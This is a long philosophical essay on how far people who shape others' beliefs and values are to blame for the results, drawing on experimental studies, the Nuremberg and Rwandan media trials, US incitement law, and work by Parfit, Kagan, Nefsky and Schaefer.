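A defender could reply that people who act through others usually know less about what will happen and have less control over it, so it makes sense to blame them less until we learn otherwise. Murray and Lombrozo explain their own results similarly. A hitman might disobey, so the death depends less reliably on the wishes of the person who hired him. The reply is especially strong for the cancer drug, because participants weren't told whether the seller knew what the buyer would charge and could reasonably have given it the benefit of the doubt.

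To test the reply, we need cases in which the indirect agent knows and intends as much as the direct one. Two sets of results suggest that people can blame the indirect agent less even when that agent's knowledge is clear. Paharia and colleagues found that differences in perceived foreknowledge and control could not fully explain the lower blame. Phillips and Shaw describe research by Coffman in which people blamed a selfish person less for using an intermediary, even when that person knew what the intermediary would do and involved the intermediary for that reason.

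People judge indirect agents differently when they reflect more. In another experiment, Paharia and colleagues found that indirectness reduced blame only to the extent that it suggested the agent had less foreknowledge or control. Participants likewise blamed Adam almost as much as Ben when they rated both men and knew that Adam had ordered the killing.

These results support treating indirectness only as evidence of how much an agent knew and controlled. We can reasonably rely on that evidence when we know little about an influencer, but once we have the organiser's campaign plan and her opinion polls, we should judge her by those. This agrees with Blomberg's view that Stringer can be as much to blame for telling Omar the truth as for firing the gun himself.

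The argument assumes that people judge better when they compare cases, which isn't always true. Paharia and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay more for a like-new dictionary with 10,000 entries than for a torn one with 20,000, until they saw the two together. Comparison helped there, because few people know how many entries a dictionary should have. They also cite a study of business students who, judging each job alone, were more likely to accept a $75,000 job when classmates earned the same than an $85,000 job when classmates earned $95,000. The students reversed this preference when they compared the jobs. It is less clear that they were right to, since someone who takes the $85,000 job may keep minding the unfairness.

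### From single acts to lasting values

Nearly all these experiments concern a single act, such as a killing or a price rise. Even the tourist's pill gives the businessman a sudden desire rather than a new standard for judging what is right. Participants might react differently to residents who had lived with their changed values for ten years and voted according to them.

A few studies are more relevant, but they concern the person influenced. According to Murray and Lombrozo, Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's cases and found that participants attributed different degrees of responsibility to the murderer in each. The only case in which they judged him not responsible was the one where somebody had directly implanted his desires. They still held him responsible when his community had trained him to be selfish, and many would presumably also hold residents responsible if the planner had influenced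 them through schools and local media.

Chandra Sripada found that people excused a man who killed after a scientist had indoctrinated him, partly because the killing didn't seem to reflect who he really was. If that explanation is right, people might excuse the residents less as their new values came to seem part of who they were. It would still be unclear whether people would also blame the organiser less.

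The long delay between a campaign and its results might also matter. Cheung and colleagues told some of their 99 participants that Veronica survived the attack but later died in a fall because of her injured leg. Participants thought this later death was harder to foresee, held Adam and Ben less causally responsible for it and thought they deserved less punishment, but did not blame them significantly less. An organiser who intends to bring about a vote ten years later can't claim that it was hard to foresee, however many events come in between.

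## When has the law held speakers responsible for what their audiences did?

In cases that sometimes carried the death penalty, judges have convicted some speakers for words that moved their audiences to act, and acquitted others whose words may have done comparable harm. Some of their reasons concern what the speaker did, while others concern the danger of letting governments punish speech, which is a separate matter from whether the speaker is to blame.

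### Scanlon's principle

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972) gives a well-known argument for limiting legal restrictions on speech. Under its "Millian Principle", named after John Stuart Mill, a government may not justify such restrictions by citing either of two kinds of harm: the harm listeners suffer simply by coming to hold false beliefs, and the harm listeners do when the speech contributed only by leading them to think the harmful act worth doing. If the organiser's leaflets convinced a resident that he ought to burn down the hostel, and he did, the council could not cite the fire as a reason to ban the leaflets.

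Scanlon based the principle on the autonomy of listeners. People who see themselves as equal, rational and autonomous can accept a duty to obey the law but can't let the state decide for them what to believe or which reasons to act on. A council that suppressed a leaflet because readers might find it convincing would be making that decision for them. Scanlon did allow restrictions on speech that helps people do harm in other ways, such as telling a robber the combination of a safe, which gives him a means of robbing it rather than a reason to.

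According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the essay, the principle limits the justifications for restricting speech and does not list protected acts. The council could still stop the organiser from using a loudspeaker van at midnight, because its reason would be the noise. The principle also settles little about how to judge her. A resident who accepts it can still blame her for the fire, since blaming her doesn't prevent anybody from reading the leaflet and making up their own mind.

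The essay bears on blame at one point, where Scanlon writes that when a listener acts on reasons a speaker has given him, the speaker's contribution is "superseded by the agent's own judgment". This view is close to the Voluntary Intervention Principle and faces the same difficulties, such as explaining why reformers like Frederick Douglass deserve credit for the minds they change.

In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, Scanlon says he now believes the theory was mistaken in important respects, although he still prefers theories based on autonomy to those based on democracy. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) continues to use the 1972 argument while acknowledging that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. One difficulty is that the principle, taken literally, seems to rule out laws against deceptive advertising, because the harm those laws prevent begins with customers' false beliefs. Scanlon's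 later approach weighs the interests of speakers and audiences, which leaves more room for such laws.

### Streicher and Fritzsche at Nuremberg

After the Second World War, the Allies tried leading Nazis before an international court at Nuremberg. Two of the defendants were propagandists. Julius Streicher published *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic weekly with a circulation of 600,000 in 1935. Hans Fritzsche was a radio commentator who ran the Propaganda Ministry's home press division and later its radio division. The court sentenced Streicher to death for crimes against humanity and acquitted Fritzsche on every count.

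According to the International Military Tribunal's *Nuremberg Judgment* (1946), Streicher began calling for the annihilation of the Jews as early as 1938. The judges reviewed 23 articles from 1938 to 1941 that preached extermination, and another 26 from August 1941 to September 1944, 12 of them by Streicher himself. He swore that he had known nothing of mass executions, but he regularly read a Jewish newspaper that printed figures for the dead, including 72,729 in Warsaw. In November 1943 he quoted its statement that the Jews had virtually disappeared from Europe and added, "This is not a Jewish lie." The judges convicted him because he had urged people to murder Jews while knowing that others were murdering them.

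The judges also acquitted him of conspiring to wage aggressive war, because they found no evidence that he belonged to Hitler's inner circle or knew of its plans.

The judgment does not name any killer who had read *Der Stürmer*. It says that Streicher "infected the German mind" and injected "poison" into thousands of people, which caused them to follow the policy of persecution. This makes persuasion sound like the chemist's drug. If the comparison were exact, it would partly excuse his readers, but they could have put the paper down. The conviction doesn't depend on the comparison, because what Streicher urged and what he knew are enough to support the finding of incitement.

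Fritzsche had the wider reach, since he supervised 2,300 daily newspapers. The prosecution accused him of falsifying news to arouse the passions that led Germans to commit atrocities. The International Military Tribunal gave several reasons for acquitting him:

- He was "merely a conduit" for his superiors' instructions to the press and did not devise the campaigns.
- He told listeners that Jews had caused the war and that their fate had turned out "as unpleasant as the Führer predicted", but he never urged anyone to persecute or kill them.
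- The judges saw no evidence that he knew of the extermination, and he had twice tried to have *Der Stürmer* suppressed.
- He broadcast some false reports, but nobody proved that he knew they were false. He denied that a German submarine had been near the *Athenia* when it sank, for example, because the navy had told him so.

They concluded that he wanted to rouse support for Hitler and the war, and did not intend to incite atrocities.

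The case against Fritzsche linked him to the crimes less directly. Nuremberg.media's *Nuremberg Tribunal Hears Case of Hans Fritzsche* (2021) recounts that the prosecutor, Drexel Sprecher, conceded there was no evidence that Fritzsche was guilty of mass murder. But he asked how much harder it would have been to create the conditions that made the extermination possible without Fritzsche's incitements. Fritzsche's counsel complained to the International Military Tribunal that the prosecution had never addressed how the law should treat propaganda, which he described as "the attempt to influence minds".

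The Soviet judge would have convicted Fritzsche. In his dissent, in the International Military Tribunal's *Trial of German Major War Criminals*, he argued that propaganda trained Germans to accept criminal plans and that the regime could not have carried out its crimes without it. He also disputed the finding about what Fritzsche knew. He argued that Fritzsche knew by May 1942 of an order to execute Soviet political officials, and that Fritzsche's remark about the fate of the Jews referred to Hitler's prediction that war would bring their annihilation.

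The dissent makes a reasonable case that Fritzsche knew more than the majority accepted. But someone can know about a crime without calling for it, so the dissent's evidence is weaker support for the charge that he incited murder. It matters more to the question of moral blame, because a broadcaster who tells a nation that Jews started the war, and has reason to suspect what is happening to them, can foresee that fewer listeners will object. The majority found that Fritzsche did not intend to incite atrocities, which leaves open whether he was reckless about helping people to tolerate them. In 1947 a German denazification court sentenced him to nine years in prison.

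Scanlon's original principle seems to count against convicting even Streicher, whose readers did harm because they came to think it worth doing. A defender of the principle could reply that it assumes listeners can weigh opposing reasons, whereas the dissent describes how the Nazis abolished the free press through censorship and the police. That is a good reply for the years when Streicher called for extermination, but not for the decade before 1933, when Germans could buy newspapers that disagreed with him.

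### The Rwandan media case

After Rwanda's president died on 6 April 1994, extremists from the country's Hutu majority murdered hundreds of thousands of Tutsi. The United Nations set up the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), which tried three men for their part in the media that had promoted hatred of Tutsi. Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza had helped found the radio station RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. In 2003 the trial judges convicted all three of genocide, incitement to genocide and other crimes.

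The appeal judges overturned many of these findings four years later. The ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007) distinguishes two charges. To convict someone of *instigating* genocide, judges must find that the words contributed substantially to killings, even if the killings might have happened anyway. A speaker commits *direct and public incitement to commit genocide* by uttering, broadcasting or publishing the words, even if nobody acts on them.

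Incitement to genocide must be "direct," which excludes hate speech that doesn't call for genocide. But a speaker who avoids explicit words can still be convicted, since judges may consider how people would understand an ambiguous phrase in its context.

The judges held that the evidence did not prove that the newspaper *Kangura* had contributed significantly to acts of genocide, but they found that some of its 1994 articles had directly and publicly incited genocide. An editor whose readers all ignored him could still be guilty of incitement, though not of instigation.

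It was hard to prove that a broadcast had contributed to a killing, even when the radio had named the victim. The appeal judgment, ICTR's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*, identifies four cases in which the trial judges had linked broadcasts before 6 April to later killings of Tutsi. The appeal judges set aside two of them because the evidence about the killings was too weak. In one of the remaining cases, RTLM had named Charles Shamukiga from December 1993 onwards, and he was killed on 7 April. In the other, it had named Daniel Kabaka in late March and again after 6 April, and he was killed a few days after 7 April. The appeal judges called the link between the broadcasts before 6 April and such killings "at the very least, tenuous", especially where a long time had passed between the broadcast and the killing.

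The appeals judges did accept that RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April, when the station was explicitly calling for extermination, had contributed significantly to the genocide. The trial judges had also found that RTLM encouraged Tutsi to leave their hiding places and go home or to roadblocks, where killers were waiting. Even Scanlon's original principle would not protect those messages, since they sent victims to people who already wanted to kill them.

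The judges needed proof beyond reasonable doubt and could convict only for conduct in 1994. Issues of *Kangura* from earlier years could help to explain later articles but could not support a conviction. The appeal therefore does not show that the earlier propaganda had no effect. Researchers have since tried to measure the effect of the broadcasts in other ways.

Nahimana's own case shows that failing to stop other people's speech can also be a crime. The judges found no proof that he had taken an active part in the broadcasts after 6 April, so they reversed his convictions for genocide and for personally inciting it. But they upheld a conviction for incitement based on his position as a superior, because he had the power to prevent or punish the broadcasts, knew or had reason to know about them, and did not take reasonable steps. JusticeInfo's *Three Appeals Chamber Hearings During the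 Week* (2007) reports that his sentence fell from life to 30 years.

Barayagwiza escaped conviction for the broadcasts because the evidence did not prove that he still controlled the journalists after 6 April. The judges upheld his genocide conviction for telling militiamen at roadblocks to stop and kill Tutsi.

### Words to one person

In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for what she said to one listener, her boyfriend Conrad Roy, who killed himself. In 2014 Carter, who was 17, repeatedly encouraged Roy to do it. He was 18 and had a history of depression. During the attempt he became frightened and got out of his truck, and she told him over the phone to get back in. He did, and he died. Carter was convicted in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

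The trial judge convicted Carter because she told Roy to get back into the truck, knowing the danger, and then did not call for help, tell him to get out, or do anything else to save him. He did not hold her responsible for the death on the basis of her earlier messages alone, because he reasoned that Roy had broken the chain of events by leaving the truck. The higher court emphasised that her pressure had overcome the will of a vulnerable young man.

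The case is therefore a poor counterexample to Hart and Honoré's rule about free, deliberate and informed acts, because the court doubted how freely Roy had acted. It also shows how much weight a judge may put on the last few minutes. The earlier messages may well explain why Roy obeyed, and anyone judging Carter morally would want to consider them. Similar questions now arise in lawsuits over what chatbots have written to users who later killed themselves.

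### The imminence test

American law generally gives political speakers much more protection. In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, told a filmed rally that his group might have to take revenge if the government went on suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is intended and likely to produce "imminent lawless action."

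The Court applied this test strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). During an anti-war demonstration, a protester shouted that the crowd would take the street "later". The Court protected his speech because, at worst, he was recommending illegal action at some indefinite time.

The American test and the Rwandan tribunal's test for incitement can give different results, though neither requires a crime to follow. An article that directly calls for genocide can be criminal under the tribunal's test even if its readers are unlikely to act for months, whereas *Brandenburg* would probably protect the writer.

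| Speaker | What the speaker urged | When the harm occurred | Proof of effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streicher | Extermination | While he was writing | General finding, with no named killer | Guilty |
| Fritzsche | Support for Hitler and the war | During his broadcasts | No finding that he incited atrocities | Acquitted |
| RTLM before 6 April | Hatred of Tutsi, but no direct call for genocide | Often weeks or months later | Insufficient | No conviction upheld for these broadcasts |
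| RTLM after 6 April | Extermination | During the broadcasts | Significant contribution | Nahimana guilty as a superior |
| Carter | Return to the truck | Almost at once | Found by the trial judge | Guilty |
| Brandenburg | Possible revenge | No definite time | Not needed | Conviction overturned |

### Why slow changes in values rarely meet these tests

The organiser intends the hostel to close and knows that refugees may end up outdoors, so she has some of the intention and knowledge that the courts looked for. They would still be unlikely to hold her responsible. She tells residents in her leaflets that they owe less to strangers, but she need not tell them to do anything. The residents may also break no law when they vote to close the hostel, in which case she has incited no crime.

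Proof would also be difficult. A survey may show that 3,000 people changed their values over ten years, but a prosecutor would have to separate the effect of her leaflets from that of newspapers, friends and hard times. The judges in *Carter* could examine one young man's depression and what happened on one night, but nobody could examine 10,000 residents in the same detail.

These tests can also place responsibility on the person who contributed less. Suppose another writer spends nine years teaching the town to think of refugees as vermin, without ever suggesting that anyone should hurt them. A man then tells a crowd outside the hostel to burn it down that night, and they do. Ten years earlier, they would have ignored him. Under *Brandenburg*, the state could punish the man but probably not the writer, even though her work may explain most of the crowd's willingness to listen.

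Courts have good reasons to care about timing. When an act follows words within minutes, fewer other causes can explain it, and opponents have no time to reply. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1927 that if there is time to answer dangerous speech, people should answer it instead of silencing it. The organiser's opponents had ten years to persuade the town, but that doesn't reduce her blame for what she achieved in spite of them, any more than a bodyguard's presence reduces the blame of a murderer who gets past him.

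Closeness in time between speech and act, a direct call for the act and proof that the speech had an effect matter to blame mainly as evidence of what the speaker caused and meant. The speaker's intention and knowledge affect blame directly. A listener's vulnerability may excuse the listener and make a speaker who exploits it more blameworthy.

### Legal immunity and moral innocence

Even a fairly accurate court could do serious injustice if the law allowed it to punish speakers for slowly changing people's values. Suppose that 2,000 people publish leaflets against refugees, that 100 of them intend to bring about violence, and that a court judges each person's intention correctly 95% of the time. It will convict 95 of the 100 who intend violence and 95 of the 1,900 who don't, so half of the people it convicts will be innocent. Many honest writers might stop publishing to avoid being wrongly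 convicted.

Officials could also abuse the power. A council that wanted the hostel closed might prosecute the volunteer who persuades residents to care about strangers, on the grounds that she was corrupting their loyalty to their neighbours. People who disagree about refugees could therefore agree that neither she nor the organiser should face trial.

Both arguments are about what happens when officials have the power to punish. They don't show that the organiser meant well, lacked knowledge or made no difference. She knows why she campaigned, so she can have good reason to feel guilty even if no jury has decided what she intended. Neighbours who have read her campaign plan can fairly blame her too.

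Neighbours also make mistakes, and someone they blame publicly can lose their job or friends. Neighbours therefore have reason to check the evidence and sometimes to keep quiet, but a person can deserve blame even when expressing it would be unwise. The organiser's legal right to publish doesn't settle what she owes either. Even if no court can order her to contribute to the £200,000 cost of reopening the hostel, the refugees may still reasonably ask her to.

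## How is responsibility divided when influence is spread over a whole population?

The organiser could ask each of her 10,000 neighbours whether the leaflets had changed their minds, but a national broadcaster can't ask its whole audience. Suppose its news reaches 50 million adults, 60% of whom would otherwise believe that they owe help to strangers in serious need. After several years of unsympathetic reports about refugees, only 58% believe it. Many opinion polls would miss a shift of 2 percentage points. In expectation, though, the broadcaster has changed the positions of one million people (2% of 50 million), and nobody can identify them.

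Afterwards, 21 million adults reject the duty to strangers, and 20 million of them would have rejected it anyway. If nobody moved the other way, the broadcaster changed a million minds, but there is about a 5% chance that it changed the mind of any particular one of the 21 million. It could therefore truthfully tell each of them that it had probably made no difference to them.

The net figure can also understate how many people the reports changed. If the reports turned two million people against strangers and shocked another million into caring more about them, the polls would show the same 2-point change, although three million people had changed their attitudes.

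### What population studies have measured

The Rwandan tribunal had trouble connecting broadcasts to particular killings, but the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott looked for their effect across the whole country. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), he compared villages that could hear the extremist station RTLM clearly with similar villages where hills interfered with the signal, using the number of people local courts had prosecuted for taking part in the genocide. He estimated that the broadcasts led about 51,000 people to take part, roughly 10% of all participants. Militia violence also spread from villages with good reception to their neighbours, and he estimated that this spread caused more of the militia violence than reception did directly.

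The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular belief that RTLM drove the genocide. In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he compared the station's reach and the timing and content of its broadcasts with the course of the killing. He also drew on interviews with convicted perpetrators, who mostly described face-to-face recruitment. He concluded that the radio was not a primary cause, although it had some effect in combination with other things.

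His criticism is convincing against the claim that a radio station turned a nation into killers, but it is compatible with an effect of 10%, because a man whose neighbour recruited him would truthfully say so even if the neighbour had been listening to RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott adjusted for differences in terrain, but his estimate still depends on the assumption that the hills affected the killing only by blocking the radio. It also assumes that prosecutions are a fair record of who took part.

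Prosecutions also measure behaviour rather than values. RTLM may have frightened its listeners, convinced them that the authorities would reward killers, or helped militias coordinate, without changing what anyone thought was right.

A study of Chinese schools comes closer to measuring values. China's provinces introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools in different years between 2004 and 2010. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books with those who had just missed them, allowing for differences between provinces and year groups. The new books led students to trust officials more and to view China's system of government more favourably. They also changed students' views on democracy and made them more sceptical of free markets.

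Some of these attitudes, such as trust in officials, are largely beliefs about facts. Scepticism about free markets may include a judgement about what a good society looks like, which would make it partly a value. The evidence on behaviour was mixed. The students came from one elite university and had studied the books for years, so some may have learned which answers the authorities wanted. But if the reform did change their attitudes, it did so through a textbook that a ministry could issue to a whole generation.

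### Parfit's harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described the best-known case of a large harm to which each person contributes almost nothing. McMahan's *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) sets out two versions. In the first, a thousand torturers each press a button that gives a different victim a thousand tiny electric shocks at once. Nobody could feel one of these shocks alone, but together they cause eight hours of agony. In the second, each torturer's button gives one tiny shock to each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes a difference that any victim can feel. Parfit thinks these "Harmless Torturers" act just as wrongly as the torturers in the first version.

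Suppose a thousand small radio stations together produce the same effect as the national broadcaster. Each station might have its own 50,000 listeners and shift them by 2 points, which changes 1,000 people. Or everybody might hear all the stations, and each station might shift the whole population by 0.002 points, which also changes 1,000 people. If Parfit is right, spreading its effect more thinly doesn't excuse a station.

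A single large source has even less of an excuse, like a torturer who presses all thousand buttons himself. A national broadcaster makes all of its programmes, so it is responsible for their combined effect even if no single programme changed anybody's mind.

Parfit offered two explanations of why the Harmless Torturers act wrongly. One is that each torturer makes a thousand people's pain imperceptibly worse, which adds up to a great deal of suffering. The other is that each acts wrongly because of what they do together, even if none of them makes anyone's pain worse. He initially recommended the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it. Four years later, in a draft called *What We Together Do* (Parfit 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and withdrew it.

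One reason to doubt it is a case with no group. A lone torturer gives one tiny shock to each of a thousand people who are about to suffer almost the same agony from natural causes. Parfit thought this man also acts wrongly, and in a later printing of the book he added that it shouldn't matter whether the rest of the pain comes from other people or from nature. Similarly, if a small station helped harden people against refugees, it would be a poor excuse that the rest of the change came from an economic slump and not from other stations.

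McMahan agrees about the lone torturer but thinks that the total amount of pain can't be the whole explanation either. He assumes that each shock is just perceptible and imagines a thousand people who each give a slight shock to a thousand victims, with no victim in common. A million people suffer a mild annoyance for eight hours. Each person giving the shocks causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer does, but seems to act much less wrongly. McMahan thinks this is because the Harmless Torturers add to something terrible that happens to particular individuals.

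His distinction matters for broadcasters because the people they influence are often not the people who suffer. If 50 million adults became slightly cooler towards strangers and nothing else followed, the case would resemble the million mild annoyances. If the same shift led the country to close its refugee hostels, all the stations would have contributed to harming the same few thousand people, who would sleep outdoors.

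### Kagan on expected effects

The appeal to what groups do also needs a way to decide who belongs to the group. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why someone whose act changes nothing should count as a member of the group that does the harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objects that Parfit assumes there is an easy way to get from the total effect of many acts to responsibility for a single act.

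Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to explain what is wrong with an individual's act without appealing to what the group does together. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. If customers buy 67 chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and would have done so even if any one customer had stayed at home. But if they buy exactly 75, any one of them could have prevented the third order by not buying. A customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference to 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is the suffering of one chicken. Kagan concludes that she shouldn't buy it if that suffering outweighs her pleasure in eating it.

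The same reasoning applies to votes. Suppose the country holds a referendum on closing its refugee hostels, and that closure would leave 20,000 people homeless. Without the unsympathetic coverage, the margin could be anything from 10 million votes against closure to 10 million for it, with every margin equally likely. Assume for simplicity that everybody votes and that everyone whose mind is changed switches sides. Each switch changes the margin by two.

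| | One national broadcaster | Each of 1,000 small stations |
|---|---|---|
| Shift across the population | 2 points | 0.002 points |
| People changed, in expectation | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of deciding the referendum | 10% | 0.01% |
| People made homeless, in expectation | 2,000 | 2 |

A small station has only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the referendum, but its expected effect is to make two people homeless. An owner who foresees this and carries on for slightly better ratings has little excuse. The national broadcaster imposes a thousand times as much risk, and if its directors know as much as the owner does, they bear correspondingly more responsibility.

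Kagan rejects dividing the total harm into equal shares. Following Parfit, he points out that if five people together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough, dividing the credit equally means each counts as saving five. The fifth person could then justify joining the other four instead of saving someone else who would otherwise die, even though joining them saves nobody extra. Kagan's argument is about which acts to avoid, but it fits the earlier conclusion that blame is not a fixed sum. A station's blame therefore doesn't shrink just because more stations join in.

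Kagan also denies that harmless torturers are possible. Suppose a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches. With no switches on, he says he is not in pain, and with all of them on, he says he is. His answer must therefore change when some switch is turned on. At least one switch makes a difference he can feel, and each torturer risks being the one who turns it on.

### Nefsky's objections

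Julia Nefsky doubts that there is always a point at which one more contribution changes the outcome. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post, quotes her example of a meter that displays only whole kilovolts while somebody raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. When the display changes from 0 to 1, the cause is probably a slight disturbance in the machine or the room, and the display might have changed at that moment without the last increase. The post replies that if we hold the disturbance fixed, there must still be a lowest voltage at which the display would have changed. Some increase therefore made the difference, although it may not have been the last one.

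That answer works well for votes, because a voter has to choose one side or the other. Her choice might depend on her mood on polling day, but given that mood, some amount of hostile coverage would have been just enough to change her vote. A change in values may have no such threshold. The resident may notice one day that a story about a family in a bus shelter no longer troubles her, though there was never a moment when she stopped caring. But if her concern faded gradually, each report could have weakened it a little, making her less likely to help someone. So the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't by itself mean that small contributions have no effect.

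Another objection is that a contributor may know the tipping point is far away. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) rejects the appeal to expected consequences. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky draws on Budolfson's point that spare capacity in a supply chain can make one purchase much less likely to matter than the averages suggest. If reliable polls showed the country voting to close the hostels by a majority of 8 million, a small station could be almost certain that its reports wouldn't decide the result, and so could the national broadcaster, which moves the margin by only two million.

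This objection is stronger for votes than for values. A referendum has a single threshold, and everybody can see when the result won't be close. In a population of 50 million, each person has a different point at which they would change their mind, and some people are always near theirs. So a station can hardly know that nobody in its audience is close to changing their mind, even when it knows that a vote won't be close.

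*Climate Change and Individual Obligations* (Nefsky) also argues that judging acts by their expected effects gives the wrong verdicts even if those effects are calculated correctly. Nefsky's Ms Lavish drives a huge car for fun most Sundays, heats an indoor pool and flies off for weekends. Ms Green lives in a tiny flat, rarely travels, and occasionally drives to the woods to go hiking. One of Ms Green's drives could produce as much pollution as one of Ms Lavish's and give her as much pleasure. If the expected harm is too small to count, Ms Lavish does nothing wrong. If it is large enough to make one of her Sunday drives wrong, then Ms Green's rare drive is wrong too.

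Small sources of influence raise the same difficulty. Suppose presenters on one station complain about refugees every morning, while on another a tired presenter loses his temper and does so once a year. A single complaint may have the same expected effect whichever station broadcasts it. It seems too strict to condemn the tired presenter as much as somebody who spent the same minutes on a planned campaign, and too lenient to excuse the campaign because each minute of it has so little effect. We can avoid part of the problem by judging a station's yearly output as a whole, since its owner decides on it as a whole. But a thousand presenters who each lose their temper once share no such policy. Nefsky calls for "an imperfect view" in the paper's subtitle, and philosophers usually call a duty imperfect if it leaves people some choice about when and how to fulfil it.

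Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, uses Parfit's case of 10,000 people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men in a desert. One pint gives each man an extra drop, which he wouldn't notice. She thinks adding a pint can still help to relieve their thirst, even if it doesn't make the difference between one outcome and another. A volunteer who writes one article in defence of the hostels could help to save them in the same way.

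Nefsky's doubts about tiny contributions do little to excuse the national broadcaster, which clearly makes a difference when it changes a million minds.

### Why one adviser is riskier than a thousand

The stations so far all pushed the same way, but the sources people rely on often lean in different directions without anyone planning it. When they do, the number of sources matters a great deal.

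Suppose that 1,000 advisers, such as newspapers, preachers or competing chatbots, each serve an equal part of the population. Each has a lean, the number of percentage points by which it raises or lowers support for some moral view among the people it advises. The leans are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of the advisers lean by less than 5 points either way. The shift in the whole population is the average of the 1,000 leans. Because independent leans tend to cancel out, the standard deviation of that shift is 5 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.16 points. If everybody uses the same adviser, nothing cancels out and the standard deviation stays at 5 points.

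In a population of 50 million, a shift of one standard deviation is about 2.5 million people with one adviser and about 79,000 with a thousand. If leans follow a bell curve, the chance that the country moves by more than 2 points in either direction is about 69% with one adviser and practically zero with a thousand.

A thousand advisers help much less if they resemble one another. If they all read the same news agency, and the correlation between any two advisers' leans is 0.2, the standard deviation of the average lean is about 2.2 points. Adding another thousand advisers would hardly reduce it. A town with ten newspapers under one owner may therefore be worse protected than a town with three independent ones.

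Cancelling out also protects only the total level of support. An adviser that lowers support by 5 points among its 50,000 clients still changes about 2,500 of them, even if another adviser raises support by 5 points elsewhere. If changing those people wrongs them, the other adviser's opposite influence doesn't remedy that wrong, though it does help anyone whose safety depends on a national vote.

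An adviser that doesn't know which way it leans has an expected shift of zero, so neither arrangement looks bad by that measure. But harm can grow faster than the shift that causes it. A minority may be safe while 55% of the population supports its rights and lose them at 49%. If harm grew with the square of the shift, the single adviser would cause a thousand times as much expected harm as the other arrangement.

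The single adviser may be no more careless or malicious than the others, but she ought to take more care, just as a coach driver has to be more careful than someone driving alone. An editor may write her column in the same spirit after everyone starts reading it. But if she knows how many people now rely on her and checks her work no more than before, she may be to blame for a mistake that would have been excusable in a parish magazine.

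### Schaefer on moral views and dissent

A large source of influence might also try to improve people's morals. In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, the philosopher G. Owen Schaefer (2015) argues that large programmes of this kind do a harm that small ones do not, because they suppress useful disagreement. He applies this argument to both drugs and schooling.

Schaefer calls a programme "direct" if its designers aim at particular moral views, motives or behaviour that they consider correct, and "indirect" if they try to help people think better about morality without deciding what they should conclude. This is an unusual use of "direct", because it doesn't depend on whether someone acts on the brain.

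| | Aims at particular moral views ("direct") | Aims at better moral thinking ("indirect") |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | A pill that makes people more altruistic | A pill that helps people reason more clearly |
| Schooling | Lessons that drill pupils in moral principles | Lessons in logic and in spotting bias |

Schaefer (2014), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, decided against calling the two approaches substantive and procedural, because even an indirect programme depends on some substantive claims about which ways of thinking lead to better moral views.

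Schaefer's main argument against direct programmes comes from John Stuart Mill. The designers of any policy may be wrong about morality, but people can usually discover the mistake by listening to those who disagree. A programme that makes nearly everyone share its designers' view leaves few people to point out its faults. Schaefer adds that people reason less about questions on which they all agree, and that they lose some individuality when the designers' judgement replaces their own. He thinks biological methods may reduce individuality more than social pressure does, because people usually have less control over them.

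The Chinese textbook reform was direct in Schaefer's sense, since government documents stated what attitudes it should produce. If he is right, it may have harmed even students whose opinions it didn't change, because they had fewer classmates to argue with. A single teacher who converts 30 pupils hardly affects the number of critics in a country. A ministry or a dominant broadcaster is therefore responsible for the loss of dissent as well as for any wrong to each person it influences. Schaefer thinks that several organisations with different programmes could cause a similar loss if together they displaced everyone else's views.

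Supporters of moral enhancement might limit a programme to traits that nobody opposes, such as altruism and a sense of justice. Schaefer replies that people disagree about how much altruism morality demands and what justice is, and a drug or a syllabus would have to assume an answer. Others argue that a catastrophe such as nuclear war would be worse than a lack of dissent. Schaefer responds with Mill's example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christians because he thought society would fall apart without a common faith. But Schaefer accepts that his objections may not be decisive if humanity's survival really depended on such a programme.

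Schaefer exempts rational argument because it leaves the listener to decide, but rational argument can also reduce dissent. If abolitionists convince a country by argument, it has fewer defenders of slavery, just as a country that takes a drug against racism has fewer defenders of racism. So a fall in dissent can't be what makes a programme objectionable. The better objection is that some programmes leave people less able to notice and correct a mistake. A school that teaches concern for strangers, and also teaches how opponents of that view argue, might reduce dissent without weakening this ability. Its teaching would still be direct in Schaefer's sense, because it aims at a particular conclusion.

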